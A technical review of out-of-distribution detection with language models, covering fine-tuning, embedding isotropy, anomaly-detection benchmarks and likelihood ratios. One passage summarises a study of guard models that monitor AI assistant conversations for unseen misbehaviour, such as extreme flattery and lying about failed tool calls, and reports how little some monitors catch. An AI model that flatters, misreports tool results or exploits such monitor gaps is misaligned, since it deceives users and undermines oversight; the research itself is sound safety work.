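Liu and colleagues fine-tuned no model above 7B, so their results don't show how fine-tuning affects detection in larger models. The bell-curve distance d gives a rough range of possible effects. On Banking, fine-tuning the 7B model adds about 0.80 standard deviations to d, and moving from the frozen 7B model to the frozen 65B one adds 0.67. If the gains from fine-tuning and size added up, a fine-tuned 65B model would reach an AUROC of about 0.988 on Banking and 0.997 on Travel. But a larger model may already represent the distinctions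 between intents that a smaller one learns from fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning it would add little.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7B and 13B. On CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, their likelihood ratio scored 0.917 with the 7B model and 0.915 with the 13B model. The larger model did no better, but the increase in size is small, and frozen LLaMA gained only 0.012 on Banking from the same increase.

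The nearest thing to a test at larger sizes comes from AI safety. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to classify conversations with an AI assistant as safe or unsafe, which is discriminative fine-tuning with two classes. They added a Mahalanobis score computed from the guard model's embeddings and tested the combination on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. The table gives the average share of bad conversations caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of safe ID conversations.

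| Model | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% |

In the Qwen models, the benefit of the distance score grows with model size, from 4.8 points to 7.6. In Gemma, the benefit shrinks at 27B. Feng and colleagues think this may be because they used the same training settings at every size.

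These figures show that distances in a large fine-tuned model carry useful information. Feng and colleagues compare them with distances in the frozen model only for the 9B model. With the last token's embedding, distances in the frozen model raised the catch rate from 38.8% to 39.4%, while those in the fine-tuned model raised it to 44.8%. Another of their tables gives the fine-tuned figure as 43.1%, which would make the advantage smaller. When they averaged the embeddings of all tokens instead, both models reached 39.3%. The advantage appears mainly at the last token, where the classifier is attached.

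There is some evidence that fine-tuning still helps distance-based detection at 9B parameters, on a task quite unlike sorting bank queries. Whether it helps in models near 65B is an open question.

### How few examples are enough?

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one, five or ten examples per class. The table gives the AUROC of cosine similarity, with classification accuracy in brackets.

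| ID data | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.954 (53.5%) | 0.973 (66.4%) | 0.991 (85.7%) | 0.993 (97.6%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.991 (46.3%) | 0.991 (71.3%) | 0.996 (79.6%) | 0.993 (94.4%) |
| Banking | 0.905 (58.9%) | 0.962 (88.2%) | 0.968 (94.9%) | 0.964 (97.3%) |
| Travel | 0.910 (52.6%) | 0.974 (96.4%) | 0.982 (98.4%) | 0.978 (99.1%) |

After training on one positive and one negative review, the model classifies SST-2 sentences little better than chance, yet it separates them from sentences from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.954. It can hardly have learned to do this from two examples, so most of the ability must come from pre-training.

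The frozen model did better still, at 0.990. One-shot fine-tuning may harm detection, but this comparison can't establish that because both the weights and the number of stored examples differ. The frozen detector compares each text with the whole validation set, while the one-shot detector has only two stored sentences. A fair test would give the frozen model the same two sentences. Choosing the best one-shot epoch by accuracy is also close to picking one at random, because accuracy on two validation sentences can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

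On Banking, one-shot fine-tuning gives 0.905, slightly above the frozen model's 0.891, although the fine-tuned model stores one example per intent instead of 20. Fewer stored examples would normally weaken cosine similarity, so the training itself probably helped. The detector is still poor, accepting 51.0% of unsupported requests.

Fine-tuning on five or ten examples gives most of the near-OOD benefit. Using the full training set instead of ten examples doesn't raise the cosine score's AUROC on either intent test, though it lowers FPR95 a little on both. The output-based scores need more data. On Banking, the energy score's FPR95 drops from 34.6% with ten examples to 22.5% with the full set.

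Fine-tuning on five examples per intent also helped in a company's working dialogue system. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA to read a user's message and descriptions of three candidate intents, then either pick one or answer that the message is out of scope. They had no out-of-scope messages to train on, so they made some by pairing ordinary requests with three wrong intents. When the model handled every message, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages it caught from 40.3% to 69.8%.

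Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the messages the model rejected were ones the system supported. Accuracy on supported requests rose from 76.8% to 85.6% on the company's data. It fell on all three public chatbot datasets Zaera and colleagues tried, in one case from 80.6% to 74.3%. A model that has learned to reject incorrect candidates may also reject correct ones more often.

### Writing the class name or adding a classifier?

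Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA discriminatively, with a new classification layer, and compared this with generative fine-tuning by tracking detection on SST-2 during training. Generative fine-tuning gave better detection with every score, and the difference was largest for the distance-based scores. They conclude that discriminative fine-tuning harms distance-based detection in LLaMA as it does in RoBERTa, and that generative fine-tuning solves the problem.

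Their explanation is that generative training sorts the ID texts into one cluster per class but keeps a clear gap between those clusters and the OOD texts. They support this with a two-dimensional plot of embeddings after generative training, but the plot uses newsgroup posts. They include no matching plot for a discriminatively fine-tuned model, so the evidence doesn't show that discriminative fine-tuning would have closed the gap.

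There is reason to expect fine-tuning to affect detection, because a two-class classifier only has to place each text on a line from negative to positive. It doesn't need the other features that distinguish a film review from a trivia question. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang et al., 2026) describes an extreme version of this in models trained on a single domain. Nearly all the variation in the embeddings lies in at most C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes, and the model suppresses the other directions for both ID and OOD inputs. With two classes, that leaves one dimension in which to measure distance.

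Generative fine-tuning starts with an output layer that already fits the model's embeddings. A new classification layer starts with random weights, and correcting them during fine-tuning can disturb the embeddings, as described in Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion. The generative model also has to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, rather than above just one other class. These differences don't guarantee that the generative model will keep reviews and trivia apart, because neither method trains on trivia.

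Feng and colleagues found signs of such a collapse in their 32B guard model. Its ID conversations lay mostly along a single line, from safe to unsafe. Flattering replies also lay near that line, and the Mahalanobis score improved their detection relatively little. Conversations containing insecure code lay further from the line, and their detection improved more in relative terms, although the detector still caught only 3.2% of them. At 9B, however, distances worked better in the fine-tuned model than in the frozen one, so training with two classes evidently doesn't always ruin distance-based detection.

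Liu and colleagues' follow-up study also weakens the case for generative fine-tuning. It compared the methods on the near-OOD intent tests, using LLaMA-7B and cosine similarity. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Examples per class | Banking, generative | Banking, discriminative | Travel, generative | Travel, discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.962 (25.5%) | 0.924 (39.0%) | 0.974 (14.8%) | 0.967 (17.6%) |
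| 10 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.955 (26.6%) | 0.982 (7.8%) | 0.984 (7.5%) |
| All | 0.964 (14.7%) | 0.964 (19.7%) | 0.978 (4.9%) | 0.996 (1.3%) |

Generative fine-tuning is clearly better than discriminative fine-tuning on Banking with five examples. With all the data, the two have equal AUROCs on Banking, and discriminative fine-tuning is better on Travel. Discriminative fine-tuning also classifies supported requests more accurately in all six comparisons. Part of that advantage could come from the scoring, because a generated answer counts as correct only if it matches the class name exactly.

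The generative figures come from the earlier paper, which trained models for up to 50 epochs and chose checkpoints by validation accuracy. The discriminative models trained for 25 epochs, with checkpoints chosen by lowest validation loss. Even with these differences, a general advantage for generative fine-tuning should not have disappeared on the first new datasets. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists this advantage as a finding about large language models, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that generative fine-tuning did better on one far-OOD sentiment task, and on one near-OOD task when examples were scarce.

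Liu and colleagues propose a third method. The model embeds each class name, preceded by a few trainable vectors, to produce a prototype for the class. Training then pulls each request towards the prototype of its class and away from the others. A penalty, the average squared cosine similarity between prototypes, pushes the prototypes towards right angles. With five examples per class on Banking, the method reached an AUROC of 0.970 and a classification accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 88.2% accuracy for generative fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the AUROC was 0.950. The training objective seems to matter most when there is little data to train on.

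### Training for too long

In nearly all of Liu and colleagues' training curves, detection at first improves along with classification accuracy, but it can get worse later in training. This decline was clearest on the far-OOD tests, both with one example per class and with the full dataset, and was largest for the output-based scores. Generative fine-tuning therefore reduces overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

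A likely cause is overconfidence. Even after the model classifies its training texts correctly, further training can lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 1. If the model's highest label probabilities become equally high for out-of-distribution texts, maximum softmax probability can no longer distinguish them from in-distribution texts.

As with RoBERTa-base, developers can't tell from ID accuracy alone when to stop fine-tuning. They could set aside a few known intents during a trial run, treat them as unsupported, and track how well each score detects them.

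### Bank balances and bill balances

The gap between small and large fine-tuned models is widest on near-OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same Banking data and compared its AUROC with LLaMA-7B's.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.670 | 0.717 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |

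With newsgroup posts as ID data, the two fine-tuned models' cosine scores were only 0.015 apart.

The errors on Banking involve requests that share most of their vocabulary with known intents. In one case, the known intents include "bank balance", with requests such as "what's my account balance", but not "bill balance". RoBERTa misclassified most bill questions, including "what are my bills this month", as bank-balance requests. LLaMA usually got these right but failed on "what is the balance on my bills".

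RoBERTa's low scores are a little surprising, because RoBERTa-base reached 0.976 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it. The number of classes may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods using class labels do well on the full CLINC150 because its 150 intents provide so much information. The Banking test has only seven or eight known intents, and its unknown intents come from the same narrow domain.

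Size can't explain the whole gap between RoBERTa and LLaMA. After the same fine-tuning, OPT-6.7B, an older decoder almost as large as LLaMA-7B, reached 0.932 with cosine similarity, and LLaMA2-7B reached 0.970. These two models differ by almost 0.04 despite their similar size, although RoBERTa is much further behind both of them and LLaMA-7B.

A very small decoder can also detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly after fine-tuning. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical exam questions, then tested it on 100 questions from each of several other subjects. With a threshold meant to accept 95% of medical questions, cosine similarity rejected 96% of computer science questions but only 9% of nutrition questions and 2% of anatomy questions. The Mahalanobis score rejected 35% of nutrition questions and 24% of anatomy questions.

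The test is hard because anatomy overlaps with the content of a medical exam. The cosine score also compares each question with the average medical question instead of the nearest stored one, which is a disadvantage when the medical questions cover many topics. Wu and colleagues improved detection by training the model to keep paraphrases of a question close together and by drawing a separate box around each cluster of embeddings. This version rejected 91% of nutrition questions and 55% of anatomy questions. They plan to test models of up to 70 billion parameters, which would help show how much of the weak detection was due to model size.

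## Why do simple distances between embeddings work so well?

Cosine similarity is simpler than the Mahalanobis score, yet it did about as well in most of the LLaMA tests and much better when examples were scarce. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's embeddings being isotropic, which means they point in all directions equally. They describe RoBERTa's embeddings as anisotropic, lying in a narrow cone around one direction, so any two texts have high cosine similarity.

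Their measurements show a large difference between the two models, but it explains only part of the detection results.

### Measuring the cone

Liu and colleagues measure anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between different texts:

anisotropy = | Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(z(X_i), z(X_j)) | / (n² − n)

Here z(X_i) is the last-layer embedding of text i, and n is the number of texts. They adapted the measure from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which applied it to randomly chosen words. A value of 0 means the embeddings share no common direction, and 1 means they all point the same way.

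| Model | All of CLINC150 | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.473 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

RoBERTa's cosine of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of about 2.5 degrees, and LLaMA's average of about 0.5 corresponds to about 60 degrees, so LLaMA's embeddings are far more spread out. They are still not isotropic, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time.

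If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity between pairs nearly equals the squared length of their mean vector. A value of 0.5 means that a component common to all texts makes up half of the average squared length, and the differences between texts make up the other half. In RoBERTa, the common component makes up 99.9%.

### What a cone does to cosine similarity

Suppose two texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine similarity is 220/221, or about 0.995. The straight-line distance between them is still √2.

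If the collection also contains (9, 10) and (10, 9), the average of all four embeddings is (10, 10). Subtracting this average, which is called centring, restores the original two embeddings and their cosine of 0. So a high average cosine doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information about how texts differ.

The order of the similarities may survive even without centring. If m is the long common vector and a and b are the small individual parts of two embeddings, then approximately

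cos(m + a, m + b) ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2‖m‖²)

where the distance between a and b counts only directions at right angles to m. Inside a narrow cone, cosine similarity therefore ranks pairs much as straight-line distance across the cone would. All the values are close to 1, but AUROC depends only on their order. A detector that gives ID texts 0.9995 and OOD texts 0.9985 still separates them perfectly.

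### Does isotropy explain the LLaMA results?

With newsgroup posts as ID data, frozen RoBERTa-large has an AUROC of 0.998 with cosine similarity, the same as LLaMA-7B. The narrow cone that its embeddings occupy does not visibly reduce detection accuracy there. With SST-2 as ID data, RoBERTa-large has an AUROC of only 0.919, compared with 0.990 for LLaMA-7B.

On SST-2, replacing cosine similarity with the Mahalanobis score raises RoBERTa-large to 0.971, closing about three-quarters of the gap to LLaMA's cosine result. The Mahalanobis score subtracts the class averages and rescales each direction, so a vector common to all texts doesn't affect it. The improvement suggests that the shape of RoBERTa's embedding space makes cosine similarity less effective on short sentences, though the rest of the gap must have another cause.

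Liu and colleagues also use the narrow cone of embeddings to explain why the fine-tuned RoBERTa mistakes questions about bills for questions about bank balances. This explanation is less convincing, because Uppaal and colleagues' measurements on RoBERTa-base showed that fine-tuning spreads the classes far apart. The embeddings of RoBERTa-large were probably no longer in a narrow cone either when it made those errors.

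Researchers could test this directly with little computation by subtracting the average ID embedding from RoBERTa's embeddings and recomputing the cosine scores, with everything else unchanged. Liu and colleagues don't report this experiment. They also give anisotropy for only one size of LLaMA, so we can't tell from their figures whether larger models detect near-OOD inputs better because their embeddings are more spread out.

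The measure also depends on how the input is formatted. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), a paper on a shared embedding space for text, images, video and audio, reports an average cosine of 0.946 for captions given to a decoder as bare text, but between 0.61 and 0.64 in the model's native input format. Liu and colleagues placed each message in a template, so LLaMA's values near 0.5 may partly reflect the template. A different prompt could have produced Li and colleagues' much lower cosine results in the same way.

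### A few dimensions can dominate

A common vector can come from very few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the average cosine similarity between words into each dimension's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, an older language model, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. Its average value in the final layer was 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

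They call such dimensions "rogue" and distinguish two effects. A dimension with a large but nearly constant value raises every cosine similarity by about the same amount, so the other dimensions still determine which texts are most similar. A dimension whose value varies a lot between texts can obscure differences in the other dimensions.

For example, suppose the first two numbers of an embedding represent a text's topic and the third represents something irrelevant, such as punctuation. Two texts on the same topic have embeddings (1, 0, 20) and (1, 0, −20), and a text on another topic has (0, 1, 20). The cosine between the two texts on the same topic is −0.995, while the cosine between the first and third, which are on different topics, is 0.998. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation helps by putting the third dimension on the same scale as the others. Centring doesn't help,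 because the third dimension already averages about zero.

Real models show both effects. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the remaining dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation after one was removed. In RoBERTa's last layer, they explained 30% after three were removed.

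They then compared the models' similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Centring and dividing by the standard deviation worked most consistently. Earlier studies had found that the last layers represented word meaning poorly, but after rescaling they did about as well as the middle ones. If a detector does badly on last-layer embeddings, the embeddings may therefore need rescaling, rather than the detector needing a different layer.

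They found that in layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa-base, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. Tokens in other positions averaged only 0.564, close to LLaMA's value on Banking. Detectors built on RoBERTa usually use the first token, whereas Liu and colleagues used LLaMA's last. If they used RoBERTa's first token, the choice of token may explain much of the difference between RoBERTa's 0.999 and LLaMA's 0.5.

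### Are transformers inherently anisotropic?

Older results suggest that encoders, such as RoBERTa, are not more prone to narrow cones than decoders, such as LLaMA. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of about 0.6 between words in the middle layers of GPT-2, a decoder, and almost 1 in its last layer. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) also found GPT-2 and XLNet more anisotropic than the encoders BERT and ELECTRA.

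Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that attention itself causes anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. An earlier theory was that rare words cause it, because training pushes their vectors in the same direction. But they also found strong anisotropy in character and byte models and in speech and image models, where rare words can't be the whole explanation.

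They then added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. The longer they made this vector, the more sharply attention concentrated on a few tokens. During BERT's training, the internal vectors that attention compares had drifted along a common line while attention became sharper. The cone could therefore be a by-product of attention sharpening during training. But at least one of the image transformers they tested appeared isotropic, which is hard to reconcile with calling the cone "inherent".

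Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identify a set of isotropic language models, including large ones from the Pythia family of decoders. They trace the isotropy to the final layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the output layer that training had adjusted towards isotropy. This makes Liu and colleagues' low values for LLaMA more believable, and it means that a model's last layer may be much more isotropic than the layers before it.

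Size alone doesn't guarantee isotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

### More isotropy is not always better

Whitening makes embeddings isotropic by rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that it did this almost perfectly, but it improved LLaMA's embeddings and made ChatGPT's worse. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening made all five embedding models it tested worse on a broad set of text tasks, by 5.2 percentage points for one model.

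Yet the Mahalanobis score uses whitening. With a single class, it equals the straight-line distance from the average after whitening. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) offers a reason why whitening can help detection. The study looked at encoders for images and captions, whose embeddings vary mostly along a few leading directions. Whitening reduced those directions' share of the squared length from 66–69% to 9–27%, and the detection score then came almost entirely from the remaining directions.

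Directions in which the embeddings hardly vary may be mostly noise when comparing meanings, but they can be useful for detection. ID inputs stay so close to their average in these directions that an unusual input can stand out. Cosine similarity gives these directions little weight, which could explain why Mahalanobis distance worked better than cosine similarity for RoBERTa on SST-2. However, Ahnouch and Elaachak did not test large language models.

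They also found that thresholds calculated by assuming Gaussian embeddings were wrong by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to set thresholds from the scores of real ID messages instead.

A distance-based detector requires ID texts to lie closer to other ID texts than OOD texts do. This is a weaker requirement than isotropy, because embeddings can meet it even when they all lie in a cone. Whether they do depends on the embedding model and the data, and two benchmarks vary the embedding and the detector separately.

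### Text-ADBench: the embedding matters more than its size

In their anomaly-detection benchmark, Text-ADBench, Xiao and Fan combined 33 embeddings with 10 detectors on each of 12 datasets. Some tasks resemble far-OOD detection, and others are closer to near-OOD detection, such as finding negative film reviews after training only on positive ones.

Most of the embeddings come from versions of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B that other researchers had adapted in three ways. The first trains the model to fill in hidden tokens. The second adds contrastive training without labels, which keeps the embeddings of two versions of the same text close together and pushes those of different texts apart. The third uses contrastive training on labelled pairs of texts. None of this adaptation uses the normal texts from the benchmark.

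Xiao and Fan also varied the pooling, which is how a detector gets one embedding from many tokens. The table gives the mean AUROC across all 12 datasets and 10 detectors for two methods: using the final token's embedding and taking the plain average of all token embeddings.

| Model | Adaptation | Final token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Hidden tokens | 0.607 | 0.627 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Contrastive, no labels | 0.798 | 0.739 |
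| LLaMA-2-7B | Contrastive, labels | 0.808 | 0.780 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Hidden tokens | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Contrastive, no labels | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Contrastive, labels | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Mistral-7B | Hidden tokens | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | Contrastive, no labels | 0.763 | 0.691 |
| Mistral-7B | Contrastive, labels | 0.793 | 0.763 |

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.677 using the average of its token embeddings and 0.635 using its start-of-text marker. It beat the first version of LLaMA-2, which is about 20 times its size. The same LLaMA-2 reached 0.808 after contrastive training with labels, so how a model is trained to produce embeddings can matter more than its size.

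Godey and colleagues list contrastive training among the known ways to reduce anisotropy. If isotropy were the main reason distances work, such training should help every model. With the final token's embedding, contrastive training without labels raised LLaMA-2's score from 0.607 to 0.798 but lowered LLaMA-3's from 0.756 to 0.683. This is weak evidence either way, because contrastive training changes much more than isotropy.

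The final token did better than the average in six of the nine rows. Weighting later tokens more heavily gave nearly the same results as the plain average. A decoder's final token is a sensible default, but models differ enough that developers should try the average too.

Xiao and Fan conclude that deep-learning detectors have no advantage over simpler ones when the embeddings come from large language models. The table shows six of the ten detectors.

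| Detector | How it scores a text | AUROC, best embedding | AUROC, average embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the third-nearest normal text | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal texts | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the text compared with its neighbours | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Autoencoder (deep) | Error in compressing and rebuilding the embedding | 0.895 | 0.789 |
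| DPAD (deep) | Nearest-neighbour distance in a learned, smaller space | 0.873 | 0.751 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | Distance from the centre of a learned sphere | 0.850 | 0.701 |

The "best embedding" column shows results with the best available embedding for each dataset. Nearest neighbours lead in that column, but a developer couldn't identify the best embedding without labelled anomalies. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder is slightly ahead. The evidence supports starting with a simple distance, because the deep methods add little and two of the three do worse.

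Nearest-neighbour detection depends heavily on the choice of embedding. Its average AUROC was 0.698 with BERT's embeddings and 0.907 with the best embedding for each dataset. No embedding was best on every dataset, and some tasks were hard for all of them. On IMDB, where the detector had to find negative reviews, no embedding gave an average AUROC over detectors above 0.565. Positive and negative reviews share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they can lie close together even in a good embedding space.

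### TAD-Bench: small models and contaminated data

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, tested eight embedding models with eight detectors on spam, fake news, hate speech and offensive language. About 3% to 4% of the texts in each dataset were anomalies. Cao and colleagues left these in the data, so the detectors had no clean set of normal texts to learn from, unlike those in Text-ADBench.

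The table shows AUROC averaged over the six datasets, using the best detector settings Cao and colleagues found in their search. INNE is a detector that draws small random samples of the data, puts a sphere around each sampled point, and treats texts in large spheres as more unusual.

| Embedding model | Parameters | Nearest neighbour | INNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22.7 million | 0.662 | 0.692 |
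| BERT | 110 million | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| Stella | 435 million | 0.641 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 0.662 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.54 billion | 0.608 | 0.690 |

MiniLM did about as well as Qwen2.5, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. Qwen's hate-speech results are identical to Llama's in the published table, apparently by mistake, but correcting them would probably change Qwen's averages only slightly. OpenAI's ada model did better than all five, with 0.694 and 0.752.

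MiniLM had the highest AUROC of any model on email spam, at 0.967 with nearest neighbours. It embedded that dataset in 3.6 seconds, compared with 746 seconds for Qwen. Cao and colleagues suggest that odd spellings and web addresses make email spam easy for small models to recognise. Hate speech and offensive language were hard for every model to detect, with AUROCs rarely above 0.6, because these messages were scattered among normal ones in the embedding space.

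On text-message spam, the nearest-neighbour score was often worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.354 with MiniLM and 0.170 with OpenAI's largest embedding model, even after tuning. Cao and colleagues observed that the spam formed compact clusters. Each of the 144 spam messages left in the data had other spam close by, so it looked normal. A better embedding can make this worse by placing the spam messages closer together.

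INNE had an AUROC of 0.891 on the same task with the ada embeddings, compared with 0.354 for nearest neighbours. Its small samples probably helped, since a random sample of 16 texts would usually contain at most one spam message. A bank that builds its detector from old customer messages could gain more from removing unsupported requests from the stored examples than from switching to a larger model.

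Cao and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours as one of the most robust methods, based on how detectors ranked across datasets. Their table for default settings makes two rival detectors look worse than they were, because it calculates their averages by dividing totals over six datasets by seven.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of parameter count. The open large models in Text-ADBench all have 7 or 8 billion parameters and differ from BERT in design, training data and adaptation. TAD-Bench tests MiniLM, a model made for comparing sentences, alongside Llama and Qwen, which were made for generating text. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of its embedding models. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to test several sizes from one model family with the same adaptation, pooling and detector.

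## Can comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveal unfamiliar text?

Distance-based scores use a language model's embeddings, but a more direct score is the probability the model assigns to a text, called the text's likelihood. Comparing a text's likelihood before and after fine-tuning detects unfamiliar text much better than likelihood alone, and it requires no class labels. Likelihood alone can do far worse than guessing, even though a model trained on a bank's requests should assign a higher probability to another banking request than to a trivia question.

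### Why likelihood alone fails

A decoder predicts one token at a time, so the likelihood of a text x with T tokens is a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is below 1, so every extra token makes the product smaller. Researchers usually work with the product's logarithm, which is a sum of negative numbers.

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, which is a log-probability of −2.3. An SST-2 sentence of average length (19 tokens) then has a log-likelihood of about −44, and a newsgroup post of average length (289 tokens) has a log-likelihood of about −665. For the post to have the same log-likelihood as the sentence, each of its tokens would need a probability of 0.86, far higher than a model can assign throughout ordinary prose.

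Zhang and colleagues tested this score with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, using newsgroup posts as ID data. Its AUROC was 0.008 against film-review sentences from SST-2, meaning that a random post had a higher likelihood than a random sentence in less than 1% of pairs. The AUROC was 0.002 against the short image captions of Multi30K. The score did much better against IMDB reviews (0.755), which are nearly as long as the posts. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992 on SST-2, but the resulting detector would mostly reject short texts.

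Their notation implies that these likelihoods come from the base model without fine-tuning, although the earlier work they follow used models trained on the in-distribution data. In either case, text length would affect the likelihoods more than anything else.

One remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a paper on measuring language models' uncertainty about their own output, warns that this can overcorrect and penalise short texts instead.

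### Images of equal size show the same problem

Length can't be the only cause, because the same failure occurs with images of identical size. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the likelihood of new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while pictures of house numbers, a kind of image the model wasn't trained on, averaged 2.39.

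The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of image model. It happened throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. When the datasets were swapped, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, note that a model is particularly likely to assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to in-distribution (ID) data when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general explanation, that ID inputs need not be the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability.

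A biased coin illustrates this. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But all heads comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts, because there is one such sequence and trillions with 10 tails. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would have good reason to suspect a different coin. Likewise, a detector should treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, as well as unusually low ones. A test built on this idea detected several of the difficult image cases.

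Distances can fail in a similar way. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarised how a language model's internal activations change from layer to layer and used these features to measure each text's distance from a set of ordinary tweets. Hateful tweets formed a more compact group than ordinary ones, so many of them lay closer to the reference set, and the AUROC was 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.644 with the same features, which shows that they contained useful information even though the distance tended to rank the tweets in the wrong order.

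### Deriving the likelihood ratio

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the best possible detector when both distributions are known. Let p_in(x) be the probability of a text among ID inputs and p_out(x) its probability among OOD inputs. Of all detectors that wrongly reject a given share of ID inputs, the one that catches the most OOD inputs rejects those with the highest values of

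p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Suppose a bank is willing to reject at most 5% of supported requests by mistake. One type of message makes up 5% of supported requests and 10% of unsupported ones, and another makes up 5% of supported requests and 60% of unsupported ones. The bank can reject only one type without exceeding its limit, and rejecting the second catches six times as many unsupported requests. Likelihood under the ID distribution doesn't distinguish the two types, because it is 5% for both, but the ratio of unsupported to supported likelihood is 2 for the first and 12 for the second.

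Nobody knows p_out for a deployed system, so a detector needs a substitute, which Zhang and colleagues call an OOD proxy. Using likelihood alone assumes that every possible string of characters is equally probable among OOD inputs, so the numerator is constant and only p_in affects the ranking. But users send meaningful language rather than random strings, and a pre-trained language model gives a reasonable estimate of how probable any piece of meaningful language is.

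The fine-tuned model stands in for p_in, which gives the score

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

or, in logarithms, log S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x). Here a higher score means that the text looks more out-of-distribution, the reverse of the distance-based and output-based scores.

Two made-up texts show how this deals with length:

| Text | Log-likelihood, base | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Log ratio |
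|---|---|---|---|
| ID newsgroup post | −70 | −60 | −10 |
| Short OOD text | −25 | −27 | +2 |

The short text has the higher likelihood under both models, so likelihood alone would accept the short text before the post. The likelihood ratio puts them in the right order because fine-tuning made the post about 22,000 times as probable as before (e¹⁰) and the short text only about a seventh as probable (e⁻²).

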